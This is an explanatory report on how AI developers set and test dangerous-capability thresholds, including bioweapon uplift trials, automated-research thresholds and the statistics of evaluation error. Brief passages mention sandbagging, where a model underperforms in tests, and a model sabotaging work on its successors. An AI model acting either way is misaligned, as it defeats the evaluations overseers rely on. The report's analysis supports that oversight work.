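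The current version therefore requires progress to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant contributions from AI, and also twice as fast as the fastest extended progress it has seen without them, over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

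The second comparison matters if ordinary progress slows down. Suppose it would have fallen to a threefold scale-up a year because the easy ideas had run out, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, since two threefold scale-ups make a ninefold one. In a drug trial, that doubling would be the treatment effect, just as lecanemab's effect is the difference between two groups that both get worse. But a ninefold year is no faster than the best earlier years, so the threshold isn't crossed. Anthropic clarified this in July 2026, arguing that progress in such a case might well continue at the same pace, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of a runaway acceleration.

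Defining the threshold by the overall pace of research is defensible, but AI could be doing much of the work while that pace looks ordinary. A company that watched only the pace would miss how dependent its research had become on AI. The separate test for AI replacing the research staff covers some of this, but only once the replacement is complete.

OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is higher than Anthropic's threshold. One of its two tests is whether a model makes it possible to produce a new generation in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks), and to sustain that pace for several months. If 2024 had brought a ninefold scale-up, a full year at five times that pace would bring a scale-up of 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold. Progress at three times the normal rate could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold without meeting this test. OpenAI's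 other test, a superhuman AI research scientist, might give an earlier warning, but it has no numerical threshold.

### How sure must the developer be?

For most models, OpenAI starts with automated tests. Each test has an *indicative threshold*, a score chosen beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical. The results go to a group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, which can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for a closer investigation by experts or outside laboratories. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

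These options look much like go, stop and consider. But OpenAI's group weighs all the evidence in what the company calls a holistic judgment, so nobody can work out the operating characteristics in advance, such as how likely the group would be to clear a model that was truly at the High level.

OpenAI recognizes that underestimating a model's abilities is more dangerous than overestimating them. *Elicitation*, the effort to bring out a model's full ability during a test, is never complete, so the company treats each result as a lower bound on what the model could do. It tests versions that rarely refuse dangerous requests, with the best available tools. If it suspects *sandbagging*, in which a model performs worse in tests than in real use, it may use a cautious upper estimate. In its newer framework, OpenAI also says that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because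 it couldn't rule this out. The FDA applied the same burden of proof to diabetes drugs. But OpenAI gives these decisions as examples of past caution, and sets no margin or confidence level that would commit it to doing the same in future.

Google DeepMind deals with part of the problem through *alert thresholds*. It runs early-warning tests and sets the alert low enough to flag a model that might reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. Suppose the critical level corresponds to a score of 60. If scores could rise by 15 points between rounds, and tests could miss 5 points of ability, the alert should be at 40. The rule has the same form as the FDA's gate for harm:

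clear the model only if score + allowance < critical level.

A larger drug trial reduces the margin needed for statistical uncertainty, but an alert threshold for AI capabilities also needs a margin for future improvements, which more testing today can't reveal.

Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, must make such allowances. They define *risk tiers* for each major danger. The tiers must be measurable and refer to what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier that the company's model hasn't reached. Companies must also include a safety margin for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model and safeguards that work less well than expected. They choose the size of the margin themselves.

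OpenAI describes its cyber tiers as measurable, but the second one covers models that give "substantial capability uplift to small organizations", which leaves room for interpretation. The company sets no tiers for harmful manipulation, such as election interference, because it considers the field too new and thinks monitoring after release would work better than testing beforehand.

From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. Under the current version, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months stating whether it believes its models have crossed a threshold. The developer is now expected to make a strong argument mainly after a model crosses a threshold, when it should show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

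One of its thresholds requires very little evidence. It covers AI systems with wide access to sensitive work, such as training their own successors. A model crosses it once the model could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely. The developer's argument can be simple at first, for example that the model isn't capable enough, but must become more rigorous as the risk gets harder to rule out.

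### After the threshold

OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards before the release of a model at its High level, except for self-improvement, where it requires only tighter security. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards even during development, and the framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified those safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was revising the framework in August 2026.

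Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, also included a commitment to pause if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The current version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, because the company now believes that pausing alone could put less careful developers in the lead. For models that can help novices make weapons, Anthropic will keep at least its existing protections, which include filters on dangerous answers and controls on who can bypass them. For automated research, it lists its own security and monitoring projects. It also recommends that every developer be able to show that even a hostile state couldn't use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't promise to meet that standard alone.

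Anthropic promises to delay a model that crosses the automated research threshold if the company has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong protections that it hasn't yet matched. It says it might also pause in other cases. So the same capability can lead to a delay in one year and not in another, depending on what other companies are doing. A harm margin for a drug can also depend on the alternatives, but the regulator makes that judgment for every company.

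### Why so few numbers?

Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold, and for developers to use 1% of a model's computing power on elicitation. The company dropped both figures in 2024, saying that specific methods went out of date as research advanced and that the science of testing wasn't mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. It also stopped fixing its tests in advance, because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one, and a predefined test could miss a new danger or trigger a warning too early.

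SaferAI, a French organization that rates safety frameworks, called the change a step backwards. It argued that outsiders can check whether a company has kept to a number, but not whether it has kept to a qualitative description. Anthropic partly agrees, conceding that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It would prefer independent bodies, eventually under government rules, to decide whose arguments are good enough.

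The developers have a good case against committing to specific tests, because a set of biology questions that challenged models in 2024 may no longer measure anything useful two years later. But a company can commit to the smallest effect that matters without committing to the test that measures it. For example, it could publish that it will add safeguards if a model doubles the share of novices who can complete a dangerous procedure, and still replace the test whenever a better one appears.

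Anthropic has done something close to this for automated research. Its doubling test specifies the size of the effect but not the evidence needed to show it. Anthropic had to rework the threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and says the idea has "proven difficult to operationalize". This difficulty seems to be a point in favor of numbers, though a sceptic could take it as proof that they are premature. To apply the number, Anthropic had to decide whether to count a case in which AI merely offsets a slowdown, and nobody has had to make that kind of decision about "significantly help".

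Thresholds stated only in words have the same weakness as NICE's judgments on antidepressants after it dropped its 3-point criterion. Unlike NICE, which was independent, AI developers are judging their own products.

### Working back from a tolerable risk

A numerical threshold also needs a justification, and Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) propose a way to find one in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*. They distinguish capability thresholds from *risk thresholds*, which set directly how much harm is too much. A risk threshold might limit how much a model may raise the yearly probability of an attack that causes a given amount of damage.

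An invented example shows how one kind of threshold could generate the other. Suppose a government will tolerate one extra successful biological attack per century, or 0.01 a year, and experts think that ten groups a year would attempt an attack with the model's help. Then

tolerable uplift per group = 0.01 / 10 = 0.001,

or 0.1 percentage points. An attack requires much more than laboratory skill, so suppose that only one extra group in 200 that mastered a certain laboratory procedure would go on to succeed. The capability threshold in a trial of that procedure would then be 200 × 0.1, or 20 percentage points.

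This method accounts for how many people use a model. With 100 groups instead of ten, the threshold falls to 2 points, because a small uplift for many attackers adds up to the same risk as a large uplift for a few. The method also accounts for safeguards. If they kept nine in ten groups from getting any help, the developer could tolerate ten times as much uplift among the rest.

The weakness is that nobody knows whether the number of groups is one, ten or 100. With one group, the formula gives a threshold of 200 points, which no trial could reach, so the model would pass whatever the result. Koessler and colleagues accept that risk estimates are unreliable, so they recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding about a model. They think regulators should eventually choose the tolerable risk, since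 the public bears it.

Cyberattacks are a better place to try this because they happen often enough to provide data. One useful tool is a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of linked events in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Suppose an attack has four steps, each with a 50% chance of success once the previous one has succeeded. The whole attack then succeeds about 6% of the time. If an AI model raises the chance of success to 80% for two of the steps, the whole attack succeeds 16% of the time. If the model also triples the number of attackers, there will be almost eight times as many successful attacks, even though each of those two steps is only 1.6 times as likely to succeed as before.

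Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of attacks along these lines. They asked experts, and language models simulating experts, how a given score on two hacking tests would change the number of attackers, their chances of success at each step and the damage. Simulations then combined the answers into a range of possible losses. In principle, a company could decide how much loss is tolerable and use such a model to find the test score at which it needs stronger safeguards. The result would depend heavily on the experts' judgment of how test scores translate into success against a real company, but their assumptions would be written down, so other people could substitute their own.

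### A threshold for every developer

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits that all leading AI developers would share. They want to keep building more capable AI but limit how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, can surpass people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before it passed each threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that without shared rules, cautious companies would fall behind.

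To compare models, OpenAI suggests *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For a passage of *n* words to which the model gave probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

perplexity = (1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ))^(1/*n*).

If a model gives the four words of a short sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, its perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. It is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between 2.8 equally likely words. Lower is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1. (In practice, models predict pieces of words.)

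OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues for measuring prediction in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He claims that most methods for building AI systems draw on an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a huge body of text. If so, a measure of prediction tracks something more basic than a test of biology or hacking. He published OpenAI's own scores, although they help competitors see where the company stands, because he considers shared safety measures urgent.

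Perplexity would give developers a common scale if they all used the same text and counted words the same way, but it would be a poor substitute for tests of particular dangers. Two models with equal perplexity can differ in what they can do after developers train them further and give them tools. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that such improvements produced a threefold gain each year. Perplexity would be a warning sign, like the QT interval. However, the FDA could base its 5-millisecond level on experience with earlier drugs, and no comparable record connects a perplexity score to a loss of human control.

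Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They haven't proposed a score for it, or said who would check that companies comply or what would happen to those that don't.

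## How much uplift have trials found, and how much would matter?

Uplift trials are the AI evaluations that most resemble drug trials, and in principle they could test directly whether a model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance". But that requires first deciding how much assistance is meaningful, which nobody had done in the early trials.

### Two studies of the models of 2023

RAND, an American research organization, asked 15 small teams to plan a biological attack, and gave some of them, chosen at random, a language model as well as the internet. The two groups' plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64), according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. The paper lists poorly defined criteria for uplift among the weaknesses of RAND's study and others like it. RAND concluded that language models do not increase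 the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh (2024) thought this might overstate the result, because RAND had studied only planning.

Fifteen teams is also a very small sample. With eight teams in one group and seven in the other, the confidence interval would extend about one standard deviation either side of the estimate, so RAND could easily have missed a large effect. The models dated from the summer of 2023, about six months before the final report appeared in January 2024.

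That same month, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) described a larger study of 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. Half of each group, chosen at random, had access to GPT-4. Everyone answered five written questions about stages in creating a biological threat. Experts then scored the answers out of 10 without knowing which came from people with GPT-4.

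With GPT-4, average accuracy rose by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for the biologists and 0.41 for the students. None of these gains was statistically significant, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift". The difference between the two groups' gains is hard to interpret, because the biologists used a special version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students' version refused in about 10% of conversations. The students' version dated from June 2023, seven months before publication.

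OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant without a *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the usual cut-off by the number of comparisons. Researchers use the correction because someone who makes 50 comparisons will probably find a few "significant" differences by luck. OpenAI made 50, comparing five measures on five questions in two groups. With 25 people on each side of a comparison, a true effect of 0.8 standard deviations would reach significance 87% of the time in a single one-sided test at the 5% level, but only about 34% of the time after a correction for 50 comparisons.

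Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, called the correction unnecessary. He is right that the study had one obvious question, whether the model made people more accurate, and that OpenAI could have answered it with one test. Some of his other arguments are weaker. He notes that the biologists did better with GPT-4 on all five questions, and that five coin flips all come up tails only once in 32 tries. But the five results aren't independent like coin flips, because the same 50 people answered every question. If the more able biologists happened to land in the GPT-4 group, all five results would tend to favor GPT-4.

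Marcus also points out that four of 25 biologists with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10 on one question, compared with one of 25 without it. The difference is fourfold, but chance alone would produce a split at least that favorable to GPT-4 about 17% of the time.

OpenAI had chosen 8 out of 10 as a sign of concern, though Marcus objects that the number is arbitrary. The threshold applies to one person's answer, and OpenAI never said how many more people would have to reach it before the uplift mattered. The company acknowledged this gap and called for research on how large an effect would be meaningful. It also warned that false negatives could be much worse than false positives.

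### Anthropic's two bounds

Anthropic had chosen some numbers by May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its trial gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
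| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70-fold |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53-fold |

Anthropic considered an uplift of 2.8-fold or less acceptable, and thought that fivefold or more would create significant additional risk. The two bounds leave a middle zone, like the minimum and target in a drug trial. Anthropic says the bounds come from its "threat analysis" but doesn't show the calculation. It also says it uses a probabilistic model to estimate how uplift in a trial translates into real-world uplift, and that it isn't sure of the answer.

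Claude Opus 4 scored below the lower bound, so it would have passed on the estimate alone. Anthropic judged the result too close to rule out dangerous uplift and released the model with stronger safeguards. The statistics support that judgment. If each group had nine people and the ± figures are standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift would run from about 1.8 to 3.6, well past 2.8. Other readings of the figures would make the trial less precise.

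No model could have reached the upper bound of fivefold uplift, because the control group averaged 25% and a perfect score would have been only a fourfold uplift. Anthropic gave an alternative upper bound, a "raw uplift" of 0.8. If that means a difference in scores, it was also impossible to reach, since the model group would have needed 105%. The lower bound would become unreachable too if the control group improved enough. With controls at 40%, even a perfect score would be a 2.5-fold uplift, which Anthropic's rule treats as acceptable. A ratio is therefore a poor choice for a scale with a maximum unless the baseline stays low.

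Anthropic has since run similar trials with biology experts. With Claude Opus 4.5, people with PhDs did 1.97 times as well at planning the reconstruction of a virus as with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, experts with the model averaged 0.64 out of 1 on plans for a catastrophic biological scenario, and the controls averaged 0.37. But all these trials scored written plans and didn't test whether participants could carry them out in a lab.

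### 153 novices in a laboratory

Before 2026, the only published laboratory trials of uplift had ten participants or fewer. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, reported a trial with 153 participants. Most of the authors work at Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents large AI developers, helped pay for the trial and advised on its design but had no authority over it.

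The participants were mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked without human guidance on five harmless tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

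The preregistered main outcome was completing all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

The researchers had expected far more people to succeed. From pilot simulations, they assumed that 18.8% would finish without AI and 40.4% with it, and they chose a sample large enough to detect that difference 90% of the time. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success. In the terms Cook and colleagues use for drug trials, the difference the trial was designed to detect was chosen as a realistic difference rather than an important one. Hong and colleagues didn't say how much uplift would be dangerous, and they note that researchers have no consensus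 on it.

In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without (p = 0.059), and the AI group finished about six days sooner. Among people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. When the researchers divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

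Hong and colleagues combined this evidence by fitting a Bayesian model to all five tasks. They estimated that AI would make success on another task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% *credible interval* from 0.74 to 2.62. If the model and its prior are right, a credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value, unlike a confidence interval. (The upper end matches that of the main result by coincidence.) The estimated probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%. The researchers chose this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had registered.

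An uplift of 1.4-fold in the laboratory is small compared with what the same generation of models achieved on written and computer-based tasks. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with o3, Claude Opus 4 and similar models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This interval barely overlaps the one for the laboratory trial, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference, although the two trials measured different things.

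Hong and colleagues offer some reasons for the gap. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices couldn't spot these errors. Both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because sterile technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. Over the weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

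The participants may also have got less out of the models than a determined attacker would. They had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work to a model. But people who used AI more didn't do noticeably better at cell culture. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, where AI might help more or less than it did with the tasks tested.

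### One interval, three rules

Suppose a developer must decide what to do about a model with the pooled result, and the smallest relevant uplift is a doubling (a ratio of 2, where 1 means no uplift). The table applies three rules to the 95% interval.

| Question | Requirement | Observed bound | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there any uplift? | Lower bound above 1 | 0.74 | No effect shown |
| Is the uplift more than twofold? | Lower bound above 2 | 0.74 | No relevant effect shown |
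| Can a twofold uplift be ruled out? | Upper bound below 2 | 2.62 | Not cleared |

The same data can be correctly described as "no effect shown" or "not cleared", and the two descriptions differ only in the burden of proof. The developer can release the model if someone else has to demonstrate dangerous uplift to stop it, but not if the developer has to demonstrate safety, as the makers of diabetes drugs did.

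The decision also depends on how much confidence is required. If the pooled estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which closely reproduces the published figures, the probability of an uplift above twofold is about 13%. A developer would then clear the model if it had to be 80% sure that the uplift was below twofold, but not if it had to be 90% sure. Under the confidence levels that Abellan and colleagues use for the Alzheimer's drug, 70% for go and 90% for stop, the result falls in the consider zone.

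A higher threshold would change the conclusion again. The interval lies below 2.8, the level Anthropic considers acceptable, so a developer using that threshold could rule out relevant uplift. The registered main outcome also has an upper bound of 2.62, so it passes too, but only narrowly. This makes the threshold an unreliable test, because if one more person with AI had completed the three core tasks, the upper bound would have been slightly above 3.

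A bigger trial would help, but it would have to be far bigger. The formula behind the FDA's diabetes trials shows how many people must complete the core tasks for a 90% chance of ruling out a doubling, if AI truly makes no difference:

completions = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln 2)² ≈ 88.

Active Site's trial had nine completions. To show that uplift is less than twofold at a completion rate of 6.6%, researchers would need more than 1,200 volunteers, each spending eight weeks in a laboratory. If the true uplift is 1.42-fold, they would need more than 4,000, because it is harder to rule out a twofold effect when the true effect is closer to it.

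The trial could be smaller if it measured easier outcomes. Cell culture provides plenty of data because about half the controls succeeded at it, but that success rate was also too high to double. The intermediate steps also provide more data, but using them would require knowing how progress on them relates to the feared outcome.

### Rules fixed beforehand

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* includes a numerical rule along with its 527-team trial. Researchers from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights had non-experts write attack plans, some with an unreleased AI model and some with only a search engine. One group wrote its plans without the model, then revised them with it on a second day. Specialists rated each plan without knowing whether the model had contributed.

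Under Amazon's rule, uplift is "material" if the improvement on some measure is statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction and amounts to at least 10% of the scale. This is the dual-criterion design from drug development, with the extra condition that the improvement must appear both in plans people wrote from scratch and in plans they revised. Only the radiological plans met all the conditions. The biological and nuclear plans showed no material uplift. The model improved existing chemical plans on some operational measures but didn't help people write better ones from scratch, so the improvement didn't count as material.

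Fixing the rule beforehand stopped Amazon from choosing a convenient one afterwards. But the rule requires proof of danger rather than proof of safety. With 35 to 49 teams in each group, a real improvement could easily miss significance after the correction, and it would then count the same as no improvement. Requiring uplift in both kinds of plan is also odd for a safety test, since an attacker needs only one way to benefit.

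In a further test, Amazon compared the specialists' estimates of each plan's chance of causing mass casualties with a bar based on past plots, which was 4% for biological plans. Technical specialists put the chance at 2.6% on average, and specialists in terrorist operations put it at 19.6%. Amazon used the lower figure, so the plans fell below the bar, but the higher figure would have put them well above it. Amazon's choice is defensible because a plan with bad science will fail however well the attacker organizes it. Still, a test meant to rule out harm would normally start from the higher figure and lower it only if there were good reasons to.

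Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a much smaller trial with a different comparison. Ten novices used Beam, Reflection's new model, to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, and ten used Kimi K3, a rival model. The novices didn't know which model they were using, and experts checked their plans for 14 necessary elements. The trial measures marginal risk, so Beam could give novices a lot of help and still show no uplift if Kimi K3 gave just as much.

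The estimate is also imprecise because each group had only ten people. If scores varied as much as in Anthropic's trial, the 95% interval would extend about 11 percentage points on either side of the estimate. Reflection used the result as only one input to its risk assessment and has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

Trials of written plans have one clear advantage: they are fast enough that Anthropic, Amazon and Reflection could all test a model before releasing it. Active Site's participants had most of their models by June 26, 2025, and got the last one four days before the trial ended in August. When the results appeared on February 18, 2026, most of the models were about eight months old or older, and the newest was six months old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

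### How large an uplift would matter?

The doubling in the three rules was only an assumption. Working back from a tolerable risk, as Koessler and colleagues suggest, can produce a ratio too, if the calculation includes attackers' chance of success without AI. Suppose *N* groups a year attempt a biological attack with a model's help, each would have had a probability *p* of succeeding without it, and a successful attack causes *H* casualties on average. Without the model, the expected harm is *N* × *p* × *H* casualties a year. If the model multiplies the chance of success by *U*, it adds *N* × *p* × *H* × (*U* − 1). The smallest relevant uplift is the one at which this addition reaches the most that society will tolerate:

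relevant uplift = 1 + tolerable extra casualties / (*N* × *p* × *H*).

Suppose five groups a year attempt an attack, 1% of them would succeed without AI, and a successful attack causes 1,000 casualties. The expected harm is then 50 casualties a year. If society will tolerate 50 more, the relevant uplift is 1 + 50/50, or twofold.

The 1% is hard to defend. Amazon's researchers cite a database with 89 biological plots in which the plotters apparently meant to release an agent. They released one in 23 cases, and none of the 89 plots caused 100 or more casualties. By the reasoning Fleming applies to toxic reactions, zero successes in 89 attempts are consistent with any true success rate from zero to about 3.3%. The table varies only this rate and compares the resulting thresholds with Active Site's pooled interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

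| Success rate without AI | Relevant uplift | Can the trial rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11-fold | Yes, easily |
| 1% | 2-fold | No |
| 3.3% | 1.3-fold | No, and the estimate of 1.42 exceeds it |

All three success rates are consistent with the historical record, so the choice between them affects the verdict more than the laboratory results do. The record also may not apply to future attackers. It leaves out undiscovered plots, and the plotters may have been more or less capable than the novices in a trial.

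The average number of casualties is even less certain, because one pandemic could cause more casualties than all other attacks combined. If one successful attack in 1,000 caused 10 million casualties, the average would rise from 1,000 to 11,000. With a 1% success rate, the relevant uplift would fall to about 1.09-fold. Ruling that out would take about 5,500 people completing the core tasks, or more than 80,000 volunteers at Active Site's completion rate. No feasible trial could be that large, so if developers were required to rule out relevant uplift, they would have to rely on safeguards for every model.

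A model could also lead more people to try. If it raised the number of attempts by half, the tolerable uplift per attempt would fall from 2-fold to about 1.33-fold.

The formula also requires uplift in attacks, while trials measure uplift in tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* offers one way to convert between them. In its survey, biology experts and people with strong forecasting records associated a fivefold uplift in a repeat of Active Site's trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. By their estimate, a regulator who wanted to prevent that doubling could set the trial threshold at fivefold, and Active Site's result would fall well below it.

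That conversion is a judgment, and forecasters had already misjudged the trial's results. In the accompanying forecasting study, they expected 27% of people with AI to complete the core tasks, about five times the share who did.

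## How noisy are capability evaluations?

Uplift trials are slow, so most gates depend at least partly on automated tests. A model's score on these tests can have both random and systematic error. *Random error* comes from the particular tasks and attempts in the test, and it shrinks as the number of tasks grows. *Systematic error* pushes the score in the same direction every time, so adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

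### Eight tasks out of twenty

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a test as a random draw from all the tasks it could have contained. If a model solves a fraction *p* of *n* unrelated tasks, then

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Suppose a developer promises extra safeguards for any model that can solve at least 50% of a certain kind of hacking task. The developer accepts the burden of proof, so it waives the safeguards only if the upper bound of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for the model's success rate is below 50%. The FDA applies the same rule to a drug's effect on the QT interval, with a different threshold.

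A model that solves 8 of 20 tasks scores 40%, with a standard error of 11 points. The upper bound is 61%, so the developer can't clear the model. If a model solves 80 of 200 tasks, the score is still 40%, but the standard error falls to 3.5 points and the upper bound to 46%, which is low enough for the developer to clear it.

Under this rule, a model clears a 20-task evaluation if it solves at most 5 tasks, and a 200-task evaluation if it solves at most 87. The two evaluations have very different operating characteristics.

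| Share of all such tasks the model can solve | Chance of clearing with 20 tasks | Chance of clearing with 200 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | Over 99.9% |
| 30% | 42% | Over 99.9% |
| 40% | 13% | 86% |
| 50% | 2% | 4% |

As in the QT studies, an imprecise test mostly penalizes safe models. To avoid this, a developer might ignore the interval and clear any model that scored under 50%. With 20 tasks, a model at the threshold would pass 41% of the time, and a model that could solve 60% of such tasks would pass 13% of the time.

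An evaluation needs about 210 tasks to have a 90% chance of clearing a model whose true success rate is 40%, and about 850 tasks if the true rate is 45%.

Running the same tasks repeatedly is easier than writing new ones, but it reduces noise less. Miller gives an example in which the model's chance of success is spread evenly across tasks, from 0% to 100%. Attempting each task twice instead of once cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and even unlimited attempts cut it by only two thirds. In this example, 20 tasks could therefore never give a more precise score than 60 tasks attempted once, however many times the 20 were repeated.

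### Small tests

Many evaluators calculate the upper bound by adding 1.645 standard errors to the score. For the model that solved 8 of 20 tasks, this gives 58% instead of the exact 61%. The shortcut relies on the *central limit theorem*, by which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against it for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. In its simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, and the rate was lower for shorter tests.

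The shortcut is least accurate for success rates near 0% and 100%. If a model solves none of 20 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which implies certainty that the model could never solve one. Fleming's reasoning about toxic reactions implies that the true rate could be as high as 14%. If the ability is so dangerous that the threshold is 10%, a developer using the shortcut would clear this model at once, but a developer using an exact calculation would clear it only after it had failed all 29 of 29 tasks.

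Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which stays accurate on small tests, or a simple Bayesian interval. They consider the exact interval wider than necessary, but the extra width is useful for a safety gate. If a model solved 6 of 20 tasks, it would be cleared at the 50% threshold using the intervals they recommend, but not using the exact one. A model with a true success rate of 50% would solve 6 or fewer tasks 5.8% of the time, so a developer who has promised to keep the risk of clearing such a model below 5% needs the exact interval.

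### Related tasks

Test writers often produce several tasks from the same material, such as ten attacks on one simulated network. A model that fails at one of them will probably fail at others, so the tenth task adds little information. If the tasks come in groups of *m*, and the correlation between two tasks in the same group is *ρ*, the standard error grows by a factor of about

√(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

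Suppose the 200 hacking tasks came from 20 networks, with ten tasks each and a correlation of 0.3 between results on the same network. The factor is then 1.92, so the standard error rises from 3.5 to 6.7 points and the upper bound from 46% to 51%. The 200 tasks give only as much information as about 54 unrelated ones, and the developer can no longer clear the model.

Miller calculated the correction for Anthropic's models on three published tests. It roughly tripled the standard error on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. It nearly doubled the standard error on a mathematics test that repeats each question in ten languages, and increased it by only 10% on another reading test.

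Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect by drawing many tests from the same pool of mathematics problems. The problems came from templates, so two from the same template differed only in details. Scores on 100-problem tests had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Coding tasks from the same software project were much less alike, but 40 tasks from two projects gave a score only about as precise as 26 tasks chosen at random.

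A test with only one or two groups can't show how much the groups differ. Qiu therefore recommends estimating the correlation from other models' earlier results. On the coding tasks, results from three earlier systems were almost as useful as results from ten. But these are predictions for a typical system, and the correlation varied a good deal between systems.

### Many tests at once

Developers usually run a whole set of tests. If each has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about a harmless model, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *k* tests is

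1 − 0.95^*k*.

The chance of at least one false alarm is 40% for ten tests and 92% for 50. False alarms are even more common under a rule that requires the developer to rule out danger. The model with a true rate of 40% has an 86% chance of clearing one 200-task test, but only a 22% chance of clearing all ten.

A Bonferroni correction would reduce the false alarms but, as in OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, make real dangers easier to miss. If a model has to clear every test, the developer doesn't need a correction to control the risk of clearing a dangerous model. A model over the threshold on even one test has at most a 5% chance of clearing that test, so its chance of clearing all of them is also at most 5%, however many tests there are.

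The risk does grow if the developer can choose which result to count. A model exactly at the threshold would have up to a 40% chance of clearing at least one of ten independent tests. A developer that keeps retesting will eventually get a result that clears the model, even if each test is run properly.

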